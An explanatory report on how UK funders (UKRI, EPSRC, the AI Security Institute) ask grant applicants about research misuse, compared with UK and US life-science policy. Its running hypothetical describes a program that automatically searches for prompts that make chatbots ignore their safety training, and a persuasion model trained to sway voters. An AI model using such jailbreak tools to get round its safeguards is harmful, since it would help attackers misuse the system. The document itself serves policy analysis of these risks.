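# Misuse risk assessments in UK grant applications for AI safety research

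## What does UKRI ask applicants about misuse, and how is the answer judged?

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the United Kingdom's main public funder of research, now asks grant applicants how other people could use their proposed work to cause harm. The applicant's answer, including any promised precautions, is a misuse risk assessment. UKRI contains seven research councils, together with Research England, which funds universities, and Innovate UK, which supports innovation in business. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the most important council for artificial intelligence. In the 2025 Spending Review, the government allocated UKRI £38.6 billion in a multi-year settlement, and researchers apply competitively for much of this money.

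UKRI asks about misuse because much research is dual-use, meaning that researchers do it for a beneficial purpose but its methods or results could also help someone cause harm. This includes a lot of AI safety research. For example, a team might write a program that automatically searches for prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. The chatbot's developer can use the program to find and fix weaknesses, but an attacker can use it to get the chatbot's help with a crime, and needs little skill to do so if the team has published its code. AI tools for biology are also dual-use. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* describes significant opportunities for using them in drug discovery and vaccine development, as well as new risks of misuse.

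UKRI handles misuse inside a wider policy called responsible research and innovation (RRI). UKRI's *Responsible innovation* describes RRI as a process that takes the wider impacts of research into account and goes beyond ethics, public engagement, risk and regulation. Applicants write about misuse in the same part of the form as consent, data protection and the project's possible benefits to society.

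### The AREA framework

EPSRC has its own version of RRI, the AREA framework (anticipate, reflect, engage, act). It credits Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe with helping to produce the framework, along with the Economic and Social Research Council, which co-funded the project. The three academics developed the ideas behind it partly alongside a publicly funded geoengineering project. Their 2013 paper, *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, proposes four dimensions of responsible innovation: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. EPSRC's four steps follow these closely, with "engage" corresponding to inclusion and "act" to responsiveness.

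Anticipating, in EPSRC's sense, means describing and analysing the impacts that might arise from research, intended or not. The aim is to bring out possibilities that nobody would otherwise discuss, and EPSRC tells researchers not to attempt prediction. The team with the prompt-searching program might list who else would want it and what a chatbot could give those people once its safeguards failed. Reflecting means that researchers examine their own purposes, motives and assumptions, and what they don't know. The team is probably assuming that developers will fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them, and it may have no evidence for this. Engaging means discussing and debating such doubts with people outside the group. Acting means letting the results of these steps change the direction of the research. The team might test only models that it runs itself, or give the program to developers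 and publish just the findings.

EPSRC does not wish to be prescriptive about responsible research and innovation (RRI). It accepts that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or even unwarranted, but in other areas it may highly recommend or require an RRI approach. It doesn't specify which applies to AI safety. It expects researchers to tell EPSRC and their own institutions about concerns as they emerge. This suits a process that runs for the length of a project better than an application form, which applicants complete before they have found anything.

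### The questions on the form

Applicants meet the current wording in the Funding Service, UKRI's online application system. UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, last updated on 24 September 2026, gives the core question as "What are the ethical or RRI implications and issues relating to the proposed work?" Anyone who thinks the work raises no such issues must explain why. UKRI tells applicants that assessors want to see that they have identified and evaluated five things:

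- the ethical and RRI considerations that bear on the project, both in its topic and in the way the team will design and run it
- the wider implications of the work
- how the team will get the most social, environmental and economic benefit from it
- how the team will keep unintended harm to a minimum, with research misuse and accidental harm as UKRI's examples
- how the team will manage all of this over the whole life of the project

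Misuse is one example in the fourth item. None of the five items corresponds to AREA's third step, engagement, so an applicant could satisfy them all without talking to anyone outside the team.

UKRI then asks separately "how could your research be misused and what mitigations are you putting in place". A mitigation is a specific step that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as restricting access to a dataset. UKRI uses "misuse" more broadly than people usually do. It includes research that people could use for harmful purposes, that could do harm through accidental release, or that somebody could target with malicious intent. For an AI safety team, accidental release might mean a leak of a model the team had deliberately trained to deceive, and malicious targeting might mean a break-in to steal it.

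Applicants should consider how their research could be used in the UK and abroad, and should cover every element of it, including tools, technologies and all the outputs they intend to produce. The answer should therefore address any code, datasets and trained models, as well as the paper a team plans to publish.

UKRI gives little guidance to applicants outside the life sciences. Its example is a study to find a cure for a disease or to deal with the threats from a pathogen or toxin. It directs life scientists to a separate policy statement but gives AI researchers no equivalent. It lists what assessors look for in answers to the core question, but not in the misuse answer specifically. An AI applicant therefore has to work from the general definition and the fourth item above.

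Applicants who see no problem must give a reason in the core question, but they can mark the misuse question as not relevant, as they can the other additional questions on animals, human participants and genetically modified organisms. Assessors will still look for misuse in the answer to the core question. A mathematician proving theorems about how neural networks learn could probably address it in a few sentences, but a team that builds attacks on AI models would struggle to argue that it has nothing to declare.

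### When the misuse question began, and what came before

UKRI announced the question in *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, alongside a revised policy from the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) and the Medical Research Council (MRC). It said it would add the question to the application form "from early 2026". In a notice forwarded by Stahl (2025) in *UKRI/BBSRC Policy Updates and UKRI Funding Service Function Changes*, Tanja Siggs of the University of Nottingham dated the councils' policy to October 2025 and expected the form to change in early to mid 2026, possibly later than UKRI had said.

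The best estimate for the date of the change is May 2026. In its notice of a webinar for research administrators, UKRI said that all new funding opportunities would include new "structured research policy questions" from the start of that month. The questions would be mandatory for research and fellowship calls and used in other calls where relevant. Ethics and RRI was one of the policy areas. Under that heading, UKRI named animals, genetically modified organisms and human participants, but not misuse. The date is therefore inferred from the fact that the misuse question is in the section UKRI was restructuring.

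UKRI published no separate misuse question in two calls from August 2026. The *EPSRC new investigator award* is for researchers applying to EPSRC as a project leader for the first time, and *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* offers up to £10 million for research on making AI systems explainable. Both calls include the core question, with misuse among its criteria, followed by sections on animals, genetic technologies and human participants. Applicants may see a separate misuse question only when they open the online form, or UKRI may have added it later than the other sections. In April 2025 UKRI undertook to publish all assessment criteria with each funding opportunity, which is slight evidence against the first explanation, though a follow-up question with no criteria of its own wouldn't break that promise. Applicants can check the live form to see whether it includes the question.

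Applicants also had to consider misuse before May 2026, but UKRI asked about it less directly. In EPSRC's call for a Fundamental AI Research Lab, which had a deadline of 31 March 2026, UKRI used almost the same core question and gave research misuse as an example of an unintended negative impact. Applicants had 500 words for the whole ethics and RRI answer, so a team that also had to discuss bias, privacy and data handling had little room to discuss misuse. UKRI published no word limit for the ethics section in the two August calls.

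UKRI asked some applicants about "dual-use" in a different part of the form, under trusted research and innovation, its name for security checks. In one MRC call on the older form, applicants had 100 words to list any dual-use applications, "both military and non-military", and to address export controls and national security law. This is the export-control sense of the term, which would cover a navigation system that an army might want but could easily miss a program that mainly helps fraudsters. In another MRC call, UKRI's *Population and systems medicine research grant responsive mode* (2025), the 100-word question was narrower and covered only international collaboration in sensitive areas.

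Before the Funding Service, applicants used Joint Electronic Submissions (Je-S), in which each council set its own ethics questions. Little of this concerned misuse by other people, judging by the guidance from RCUK (Research Councils UK, the councils' former umbrella body). EPSRC applicants answered yes or no to questions about human participants, animals, and genetic and biological risk, and had up to 4,000 characters to justify their answers on human participation. The closest thing to a misuse question was a box for "other issues", where applicants considered the social context of the research and anything about its motivation, conduct or outcomes that might cause public concern. For the section as a whole, EPSRC warned that it would not fund a project if it believed that the applicant had overlooked ethical concerns or failed to account for them properly. UKRI's present guidance on the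 core question contains no such warning.

### From the applicant to the award

How an application is handled depends on the call. In the new investigator award, the project lead is responsible for the application, and the university's research office checks and submits it. UKRI then invites outside experts to review it independently. They assess ethics and RRI alongside six other areas: the project's vision, the approach, the team's capability, career development, resources, and support from the host organisation. UKRI uses the applicant's plain-English summary to find suitable experts, but it doesn't promise that any of them will know much about misuse.

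Shortlisted applicants have 14 days to respond to the reviewers' comments. They can answer a reviewer who thinks a mitigation is too weak, or who describes a misuse that the method doesn't allow. A panel of experts then uses the reviews and the response to rank the application against others and recommend which to fund. UKRI aims to finish the process within six months. It gives no weights for the seven areas, so applicants can't tell how much strong science would make up for a poor answer on misuse.

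EPSRC stated its priorities more openly in the Fundamental AI Research Lab call. It made vision and approach a primary criterion, along with team capability, and ethics and RRI a secondary one. An expert panel interviewed the applicants, who could respond to any written reviews in the interview. A weak ethics answer presumably hurt a bid less than a weak research plan did, but this is a guess based on the labels "primary" and "secondary".

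The explainable AI call, which closed on 20 October 2026, works in another way altogether. Its scope includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal structure of an AI system produces its behaviour, so it is a natural home for some AI safety research. There is no panel. Applicants review one another's proposals, around eight per team, and UKRI ranks each proposal on up to eight such reviews before it makes the final decision. Reviewers who work on the technology may spot a misuse that a generalist would miss. They may also share the field's blind spots, and the applicant has no right of reply if one of them gets it wrong. (UKRI invites "high-risk" research in this call, but it means research that may well fail, which has nothing to do with misuse.)

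UKRI's process for handling misuse concerns after review is clearer for biology than for AI. Under its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, reviewers must raise any concerns, and UKRI may require further safeguards before it makes an award. UKRI's general guidance on the application questions doesn't describe a comparable procedure for AI research that doesn't involve biology.

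### Ethics approval and trusted research checks

UKRI does not give formal ethical clearance when it approves a grant, even if reviewers judge the misuse answer favourably. It leaves detailed ethical scrutiny to the organisation that carries out the research, usually a university. Reviewers still consider what applicants write about ethical issues. UKRI's standard grant terms also require applicants to identify those issues, bring them to the relevant review or regulatory body, and get approval before starting any work that needs it.

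The condition "that needs it" could matter a great deal for AI safety. A study in which researchers attack a language model on their own computers may involve no human participants, personal data, animals or tissue, so, depending on the university's rules, it may not need a committee's approval. The review of the answer on the grant form could then be the only time anyone outside the team considers how others might misuse the work.

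The trusted research checks deal with different dangers, mainly theft of research, foreign interference and breaches of export control. UKRI asks applicants who they will collaborate with and how, whether the project needs an export licence, and which areas of the National Security and Investment Act it relates to. That Act lets the government intervene in business deals on security grounds, and AI is one of the areas it covers. If the team with the prompt-searching program plans to share it with an overseas company, it should discuss who the company is under trusted research, and whether a fraudster could use the published code under misuse. The two categories overlap somewhat, because UKRI's definition of trusted research includes protecting research from "misuse".

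UKRI assesses the trusted research answers itself, as part of its due diligence before an award, whereas outside experts judge the ethics and RRI answer when they assess the quality of the proposal. UKRI says in its general guidance that it may respond to the trusted research answers by asking for more information, requiring extra controls on projects it considers higher risk, or changing the terms of the grant.

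UKRI does not explain in its guidance or in these calls what effect the misuse answers have. It gives no figures there for how often an answer on ethics or misuse leads to rejection, or how often one leads a team to change its plans. EPSRC publishes the outcomes of its funding rounds, but applicants for the new investigator award get no feedback after the panel beyond the reviewers' comments. A researcher rejected at that stage may therefore never find out whether the misuse answer affected the decision.

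## Do the AI Security Institute's own grant calls ask the same question?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened three grant calls in 2024 and 2025. The call documents that are still easy to find contain no question about misuse. AISI is a research body inside the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025.

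UKRI did not yet have a separate question about misuse when these calls opened, so AISI had no wording to copy. It could still have asked in its own words how others might use the results to cause harm. AISI didn't ask this at the first stage of the Alignment Project, the latest of the three calls. It published every field on that form, and none covers misuse. The forms for the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund no longer seem to be public, so it is unknown what applicants had to write about harm.

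### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI opened this call on 15 October 2024 with EPSRC and Innovate UK. The official listing, AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants*, offered about 20 grants of up to £200,000 for year-long exploratory projects. The research was meant to make society more resilient to AI rather than to make the models themselves safer. The UK government's launch notice, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, gave deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks as examples of the risks.

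AISI treated misuse as a subject for applicants to study. In its FAQ, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, it said it wanted to make it easier to monitor and anticipate "AI use and misuse in society". It didn't ask there how anyone might misuse the funded research. It said successful proposals would be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable", but a project that met these criteria could also help a fraudster.

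The FAQ is weak evidence about what the application form contained. AISI also referred applicants to the form itself, guidance for applicants and guidance for reviewers, none of which seems to be available now. Any of the three could have included a question on ethics or misuse, especially since EPSRC helped to run the review.

People outside UKRI and AISI reviewed the applications first. UKRI recruited them through an open survey aimed at industry and the charity sector as well as academics (UKRI, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme*, 2024). They had from 28 November to 5 December to score applications, which UKRI expected to take about three hours. UKRI's public notice didn't mention expertise in misuse. AISI also kept the option of choosing the shortlist partly at random, and a careful answer on misuse would not have affected that part of the selection.

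Shortlisted applicants then had to supply a detailed budget, information about their partners and whatever the funders needed for due diligence. An expert panel assessed the applicants and made recommendations, and AISI took the final decisions. It chose 20 projects, and later said there had been hundreds of applicants.

The funders were more explicit about research security than about misuse. They could suspend a grant if the team failed to build trusted research into the whole project. None of the five additional grant conditions in AISI's FAQ included a similar provision for misuse, although UKRI's standard terms on ethics also applied.

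### The Challenge Fund

AISI launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 for researchers at universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world. The UK government said the programme was worth £5 million. On its grants page, AISI offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project for work in fields "such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse", and described attackers who try to get round the safeguards on AI systems. The team with the prompt-searching program would have fitted this call well. A misuse question would probably have mattered more here than in the other two calls.

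Applicants began with an expression of interest, a short application that AISI used to decide whom to invite to submit a full proposal. Invited applicants typically spent four to six weeks improving their proposal with the help of a specialist, their AISI "research sponsor". AISI promised a decision within 12 weeks of the full application. It didn't say on the grants page who would assess the full proposals, or whether anyone would consider how others could misuse the results.

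The detailed rules were in other documents. DSIT's (2025) procurement notice listed an application pack, clarification questions and the terms of the grant agreement, and gave a closing date of 1 August 2025. The application pack and clarification questions no longer seem to be available, so the wording of any question on harm is also unknown.

Three months after the launch, with over a hundred applications received, AISI responded to feedback by introducing monthly payments, revising its research priorities and publishing clearer guidance on costs. None of the changes it announced concerned misuse, but this is very weak evidence about whether the application form asks about it, since applicants are much more likely to complain about cash flow than about a missing ethics question.

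### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the best documented of the three. AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them under human control. Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI led a coalition of funders that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and UKRI.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists all the fields in the expression of interest. Applicants gave details of the team and its previous work, then wrote up to 500 words on the problem and their solution, up to 500 on deliverables and timing, and up to 200 on the budget. They could also add any other relevant information. There was no field for misuse, or for ethics more generally. An applicant could presumably have raised misuse under deliverables or other relevant information, but AISI didn't prompt anyone to do so.

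AISI judged these applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team and its resources, and an application had to pass on all five. The closest criterion to misuse was feasibility, under which AISI asked applicants to show that the work was practical and to consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies". In that context, the risks are things that might stop the project from working, such as a shortage of computing power or a delay in hiring. A reviewer who read the phrase broadly could have counted misuse too, but the wording didn't require it.

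Under actionability, AISI asked applicants to explain how they would disseminate their findings, share them with important stakeholders or apply them in practice. A team that planned to keep a dangerous result private could have proposed to share it only with AI developers, who are stakeholders. But the team would still have been explaining a restriction under a heading about impact, and it could not have earned credit under any other criterion for restricting the result because it was dangerous.

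AISI did answer some related questions from applicants. In AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), dated 13 August, it said that:

- projects investigating new threats were admissible, as well as projects on defences, if they were relevant to AI safety and could show potential impact or usefulness
- applicants could request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons, in proportion to the needs of the project
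- applicants should mention any ethics approval they needed, so that the funders could decide whether payments could start before it arrived
- the funders would settle any limits on publication case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project

A team studying a new way to attack AI systems could therefore apply, and could ask for a secure computer for the work. AISI was willing to fund one kind of mitigation, but it didn't ask applicants what risks they needed to mitigate. Its answer on publication also allowed for withholding results, but it mentioned only the funders' differing expectations and commercial or sensitive information, not misuse.

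Research sponsors reviewed the expressions of interest. The published timetable gave them a week, from the deadline on 10 September to the results on 17 September. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 42 countries. If AISI kept to the timetable, reviewers probably spent little time on a danger that wasn't among their criteria.

The 101 shortlisted teams spent about a month refining their proposals with a sponsor. AISI said that sponsors might give advice on "potential risks" as well as methods and budgets, so misuse may have come up then. AISI gave only shortlisted applicants the template for the full proposal, which may have included a question about misuse that the first form lacked. A panel that excluded the sponsors reviewed the final versions, and a selection board made the decisions. Each funder could score applications by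 its own criteria, so UKRI was free to apply its usual test, though there is no public sign that it did. Sixty projects got funding.

There is a reasonable case for handling misuse this way. Specialists who talk to a team for several weeks may learn more about the dangers of its work than a reviewer who reads a paragraph on a form. Much of the funded research is also fairly abstract, with projects in economics, mathematics and learning theory. But AISI hasn't published an account of what sponsors discussed, so outsiders can't tell whether misuse came up.

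Abstract work can also be dual-use. One funded project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University, is meant to make the training of AI models more predictable and so easier to steer towards safe results. AISI says the researchers will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. Such a change would help anyone who trains models, whatever their purpose. The risk is diffuse and may well be worth taking, but a misuse question would at least have made the applicants address it.

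### Calls since the summer of 2026

AISI has changed its plans for the next round. When it announced the 60 projects, it said that applications would reopen "this summer", and AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave the date as summer 2026. By 13 August 2026, AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to run further academic grant programmes, and it directed researchers to AISI's grants page for news. AISI has changed its application process from call to call, so the 2025 form is a poor guide to what a newer call will ask, and applicants are better off checking that call's own form and guidance.

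### Open release and holding back

The terms of the systemic grants could have conflicted with a team's concerns about misuse. Grant holders owned the intellectual property they produced. In return, AISI said, they had to make "every reasonable effort" to share their knowledge and other intellectual assets with the public, and to release any software under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. The only stated exception was a written agreement with UKRI.

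The default makes sense because the public paid for the research, other scientists can check it more easily if they have the code, and AISI wanted governments and others to take up new tools quickly. But a common way to prevent misuse is to withhold something, such as a dataset or a trained model. A team that promised this in its application and then signed the standard terms would have made conflicting commitments.

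A grant holder could argue that it isn't "reasonable" to publish something dangerous. This might work, but the FAQ doesn't specify who would decide what is reasonable. A written exception, agreed before the grant began and naming exactly what the team would keep back, would be safer. The team would need to ask UKRI for this, even though AISI chose the projects.

The Alignment Project's public guidance set no such default. Grant holders again owned their intellectual property, but AISI said the project would receive a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use it and could pass that licence on to others. A team that kept a tool from the public might therefore still not fully control who used it.

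DSIT has published a standard agreement for grants that the government itself funds. None of its 30 clause headings mentions misuse, though there are clauses on confidentiality and publicity. The agreement is a binding contract that incorporates the grant application. Applicants should therefore be careful about the mitigations they offer, because DSIT may be able to hold them to these later.

### A worked example

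In a hypothetical project, a university team studies how well AI-written messages persuade voters, so that it can design defences against them. It shows messages about public policy to several thousand volunteers and measures their opinions before and after. It then uses the results to train a model that writes more persuasive messages, and tests whether a short warning makes people more resistant. The project would have suited AISI's systemic grants, whose suggested topics included AI-generated misinformation.

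UKRI now wants applicants to consider misuse of all their outputs. This team has three, and they carry different risks.

| Output | Likely misuser | Harm the project would add | Mitigation | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, with a score for each | A campaign that wants ready-made text | Little from the text, which any chatbot can imitate. More from the scores, which show what works on whom | Publish a sample with average scores, and share the rest under a signed agreement | Other teams take longer to check the analysis |
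| Trained model | Someone running a large influence operation | Possibly a lot, since it can write new messages on any subject at almost no cost | Keep it on a secure server, and test other teams' defences on it for them | Nobody else can fully reproduce the work, and staff have to handle requests |
| Paper | Propagandists and political consultants | Some, because readers learn which tactics work | Describe the tactics and defences, but leave out the training recipe | Readers have to take the training method partly on trust |

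The third column is the hardest to fill in because it depends on how much the project would add to what a misuser could already do with a free chatbot. The team can't know this for the trained model until it has run its experiment. The case for withholding the model is strong if it changes people's minds much more than a free chatbot does, but keeping it secret achieves very little if it does no better.

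The paper involves an unavoidable trade-off, because defenders need to know which tactics work to warn people about them, but propagandists can use the same information. Leaving out the training recipe slows propagandists somewhat, but the team probably couldn't withhold much more without making the paper useless to defenders.

The experiment might also shift the volunteers' real political views. The team has to address this, perhaps by telling the volunteers afterwards which messages were misleading, but the risk belongs under research with human participants, not misuse.

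A weak answer to UKRI's misuse question might read:

> We recognise that others could misuse our findings. We will store all data securely, follow the university's policies and publish responsibly.

Almost any project could submit this. It names no misuser and no output, and the university would probably require secure storage anyway. A reviewer can't tell whether "publish responsibly" means that the team will release the model or lock it away. A stronger answer might read:

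> Our main concern is the trained model, which someone running an influence operation could use to write any number of persuasive messages. We will keep it on an offline server, give access to three named staff, and delete it a year after the project ends. Before we publish, we will compare the model with a free one on the same topics. If it is no more persuasive, we will ask our outside advisers whether to release it. We will publish the paper and the average results, but share individual scores only with researchers who sign an agreement. Other teams will not be able to repeat our training, so we have budgeted 20 days of staff time to test their defences for them. We ask UKRI to agree in writing to these exceptions to open release before the grant starts.

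Reviewers could object to specific parts of this answer, such as whether a year is too long to keep the model or whether 20 days is enough. Keeping the model on an offline server also guards against theft and accidental leaks, which UKRI counts as misuse, and consulting outside advisers adds the engagement that is missing from UKRI's five criteria. The answer is incomplete because it doesn't say how large a difference in persuasiveness would count as dangerous, which a good reviewer would ask. At about 140 words, it would have taken up more than a quarter of the 500 words that applicants had for deliverables and timing in the Alignment Project.

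## How have life-science funders handled research that could be misused?

Life scientists in the UK have had to consider misuse in their grant applications since 2005, two decades before UKRI extended the question to other disciplines. *Managing risks of research misuse associated with grant funding activities* (Carr, 2006) confirms that BBSRC, MRC and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research charity, published a joint statement on misuse in September 2005. UKRI gave a later date, 2015, for its "first policy statement" when it announced the latest revision of the policy.

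### The 2005 and 2015 statements

The funders wanted to act before the government did. According to Times Higher Education's *Research to be terror checked* (2005), Colin Blakemore, then head of the MRC, thought the research community had to "put its house in order" or face more authoritarian rules. After consulting 32 members of their own committees, the funders added a question about misuse to application forms, told referees to consider the issue, gave funding committees a procedure for difficult cases, and put misuse into their guidelines on good practice. They otherwise left universities to regulate themselves.

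Times Higher Education also printed three worked examples, and in all three the research was funded. In one, scientists wanted to sequence the genome of the plague bacterium and publish it online. A bioterrorist might use the sequence, but plague still infects people, and the funders considered the sequence harmless in itself. The hardest case was a plan to turn botulinum and tetanus toxins into treatments for neurological disorders. Wellcome's neuroscience panel liked the science but raised concerns, so the proposal went to an ethics advisory group and then to the charity's governors, who approved it.

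BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust's *Managing Risks of Research Misuse* (2015) added a duty to tell the funders about new risks that emerged during a project. It also adopted the US government's definition of "dual-use research of concern", a narrow category for life-science work that others could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The funders admitted that identifying such work at the application stage might be "extremely difficult". They would refuse to fund a project if a serious risk remained after discussions with the applicant and the university, but expected this to be extremely rare.

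### UKRI's 2026 statement

BBSRC and MRC revised the policy in October 2025, and UKRI has since adopted a version, last updated on 2 June 2026, for all its funding. Wellcome now has its own *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*, which requires researchers to report near misses as well as new risks.

UKRI's statement uses the same definition of misuse as its form, which includes accidental release. This is considerably broader than the funders' 2015 position, which treated dual use as largely separate from laboratory safety. But the statement covers tools and technologies only where they overlap with biology or medicine. It would apply to a team that trains a model to design toxins, but would apply to the team with the prompt-searching program only if that team was looking for prompts that extract biological information.

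UKRI gives examples of research with potential misuse risk. Some are traditional, such as altering which species a pathogen can infect, and one is "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Several concern computing:

- using AI or molecular modelling in research on pathogens or toxins, for instance to redesign the genes that make a microbe cause disease
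- letting AI design experiments without human intervention
- sharing biological data about "sequences of concern", which are genetic sequences that the UK's screening guidance treats as risky
- giving unrestricted access to predictive or computational tools that could enable risky research

Under the last of these, a team could fall within the policy by releasing a tool, even if it never went near a pathogen.

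Researchers must do a risk-benefit analysis when first planning the project, and the expected benefits must "significantly outweigh" the risks. UKRI doesn't provide a method for comparing them, but it wants researchers to count the harm of not doing the work, which matters for a vaccine study during an outbreak.

They must also consider whether a safer method could answer the same question, and explore it first where feasible. In UKRI's example, a virologist studying how a virus enters cells can often use a pseudovirus, which imitates how the virus enters but can't spread like the real one. Considering safer methods first is probably the most useful idea in the statement for other fields, because it gives reviewers something specific to ask about.

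UKRI promises that "declaring potential misuse risks will not prejudice funding decisions". Applicants who expected to be penalised for declaring risks would have good reason not to mention them. Reviewers must still consider whether the work is justified and whether the applicant has thought enough about risks and alternatives, and UKRI funds the research only if it has appropriate mitigations and oversight. An applicant who declares a serious risk but has a poor plan for managing it could therefore presumably still be refused funding.

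After the award, grant holders must notify UKRI and any other relevant authority if the risk of misuse increases or a new risk emerges. If an organism unexpectedly acquires new properties, they must consider seeking new approval.

If reviewers or panel members are worried about a biology proposal, UKRI can take several steps before it releases the money. It can:

- seek more expert opinion on biological security or ethics
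- require a formal risk assessment before the research starts
- ask the researcher or university how they will manage particular risks
- let the funding committee recommend the project conditionally
- make funding depend on a review by the local safety committee or another appropriate body

UKRI can also add special conditions to the award, including a right to follow up on risk management during the project. It doesn't repeat the explicit 2015 warning about refusal, though its insistence on mitigations implies one. It also doesn't commit to publishing how often it uses any of these powers.

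### The American rules

The US government used lists to decide which research needed extra scrutiny. Under policies from 2012 and 2014, institutions with federal funding had to assess dual-use risks only for seven types of experiment on 15 named agents, according to Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*. Anyone else could raise concerns voluntarily. Researchers can quickly tell whether a list covers their work. But SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was not on this one in 2021, when laboratories were identifying mutations that help it escape antibodies. Some of that work could have come under a separate 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens.

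In May 2024 the US government merged all these rules into one policy with two categories. COGR, an association of research institutions, told its members that work in the higher category also needed approval from a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) say the policy was quickly rescinded. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, and agencies began suspending projects.

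The White House released a replacement policy on 28 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and defines danger by seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society.

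Research that only might have such an outcome can go ahead after review. The lead researcher first attests in writing whether the proposal meets the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, which go to a single independent review body for the whole government. That body should make a recommendation within 90 days and must report publicly on its recommendations each year.

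UKRI tries to make it safe for researchers to declare a risk, whereas the US government penalises them for failing to declare one. The US review body can audit up to a quarter of the forms on which researchers declared no concern, and a researcher who makes a false declaration can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This should discourage careless answers, but it could also lead researchers to declare trivial risks or avoid whole subjects.

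Scientists have criticised the new policy for vagueness. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that it could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

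The suspended projects were still on hold in September 2026, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They will stay on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November by its own date, and NIH doesn't seem to have published any by early December. Another part of the policy gives agencies 180 days, so the guidance may not appear until January 2027.

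The US government is much less strict than UKRI about computational research. US policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity "of concern" is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Officials will monitor AI in biology through an interagency group, an approach that Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with a ban. A scientist who wants to put a toxin-design model online could therefore face harder questions from UKRI than from NIH.

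The European Commission relies on applicants to assess their own work for potential misuse. Its 2021 guidance note, which UKRI quotes, covers materials, methods, technologies and knowledge that could harm people, animals, the environment or the security of states. This definition is broader than either the British or the American one for biology, and an AI team could apply it as written. But its breadth could make it hard for applicants to decide how much to assess.

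### How often reviewers found a problem

Funders and journals that looked for dangerous research in the life sciences found very little of it. Rappert (2014), in *Why has not there been more research of concern?*, collected these figures:

| Organisation | Period | Items screened | Flagged | Stopped on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust | To the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 proposals | 0 |
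| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 proposals | 0 |
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 submissions | 28 | 0 |

Wellcome rejected both of the later proposals because of their scientific quality, not their misuse risk. Nobody can calculate a rate for Wellcome without the total number of applications. The journals flagged about one manuscript in 5,300 and one in 2,600.

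The low numbers could mean that the screening failed, that dangerous proposals were rare, or that researchers dropped them before applying. A little evidence supports the last explanation. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. However, only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who had worried about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

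Rappert gives several reasons to think reviewers were also missing risks. Few scientists knew much about how others might misuse their work. Reviewers looked at one experiment at a time, and a single experiment rarely adds much to what is already public. They also tended to assume that research was beneficial while demanding evidence that it was risky, and they had no agreed way to weigh benefits against risks.

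Reviewers can also disagree about similar work. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* describes a 2014 proposal by EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, to modify coronaviruses. NIH decided the proposal fell outside the rules on enhanced pandemic pathogens because it didn't expect the viruses to become more dangerous to people. Some of the modified viruses then made humanised laboratory animals sicker than the original strain did. DARPA, the US military's research agency, rejected a similar proposal from the same organisation. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two proposals weren't identical and DARPA may have had other reasons for its decision.

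The number of flagged projects also depends heavily on how broadly a funder defines risky research. Wellcome flagged only five proposals in the two periods that Rappert covers. Huxiu reports that US agencies suspended 40 projects under the broad 2025 order, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so a good many of these suspensions may have been false positives.

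Musunuri and colleagues looked at oversight during the pandemic in a perspective piece, not a survey of funders. They reported how the ten countries that published the most papers on COVID-19 scored on an international index of dual-use oversight. The United States scored 50 out of 100. The UK, Canada and Australia scored 33.3, and the other six, including China, Germany and France, scored zero. The index also covers whether countries screen orders for synthetic DNA, so it is only a rough guide to what funders do. The article is more useful for its criticism of lists and its warning that many assumptions behind dual-use oversight "remain untested".

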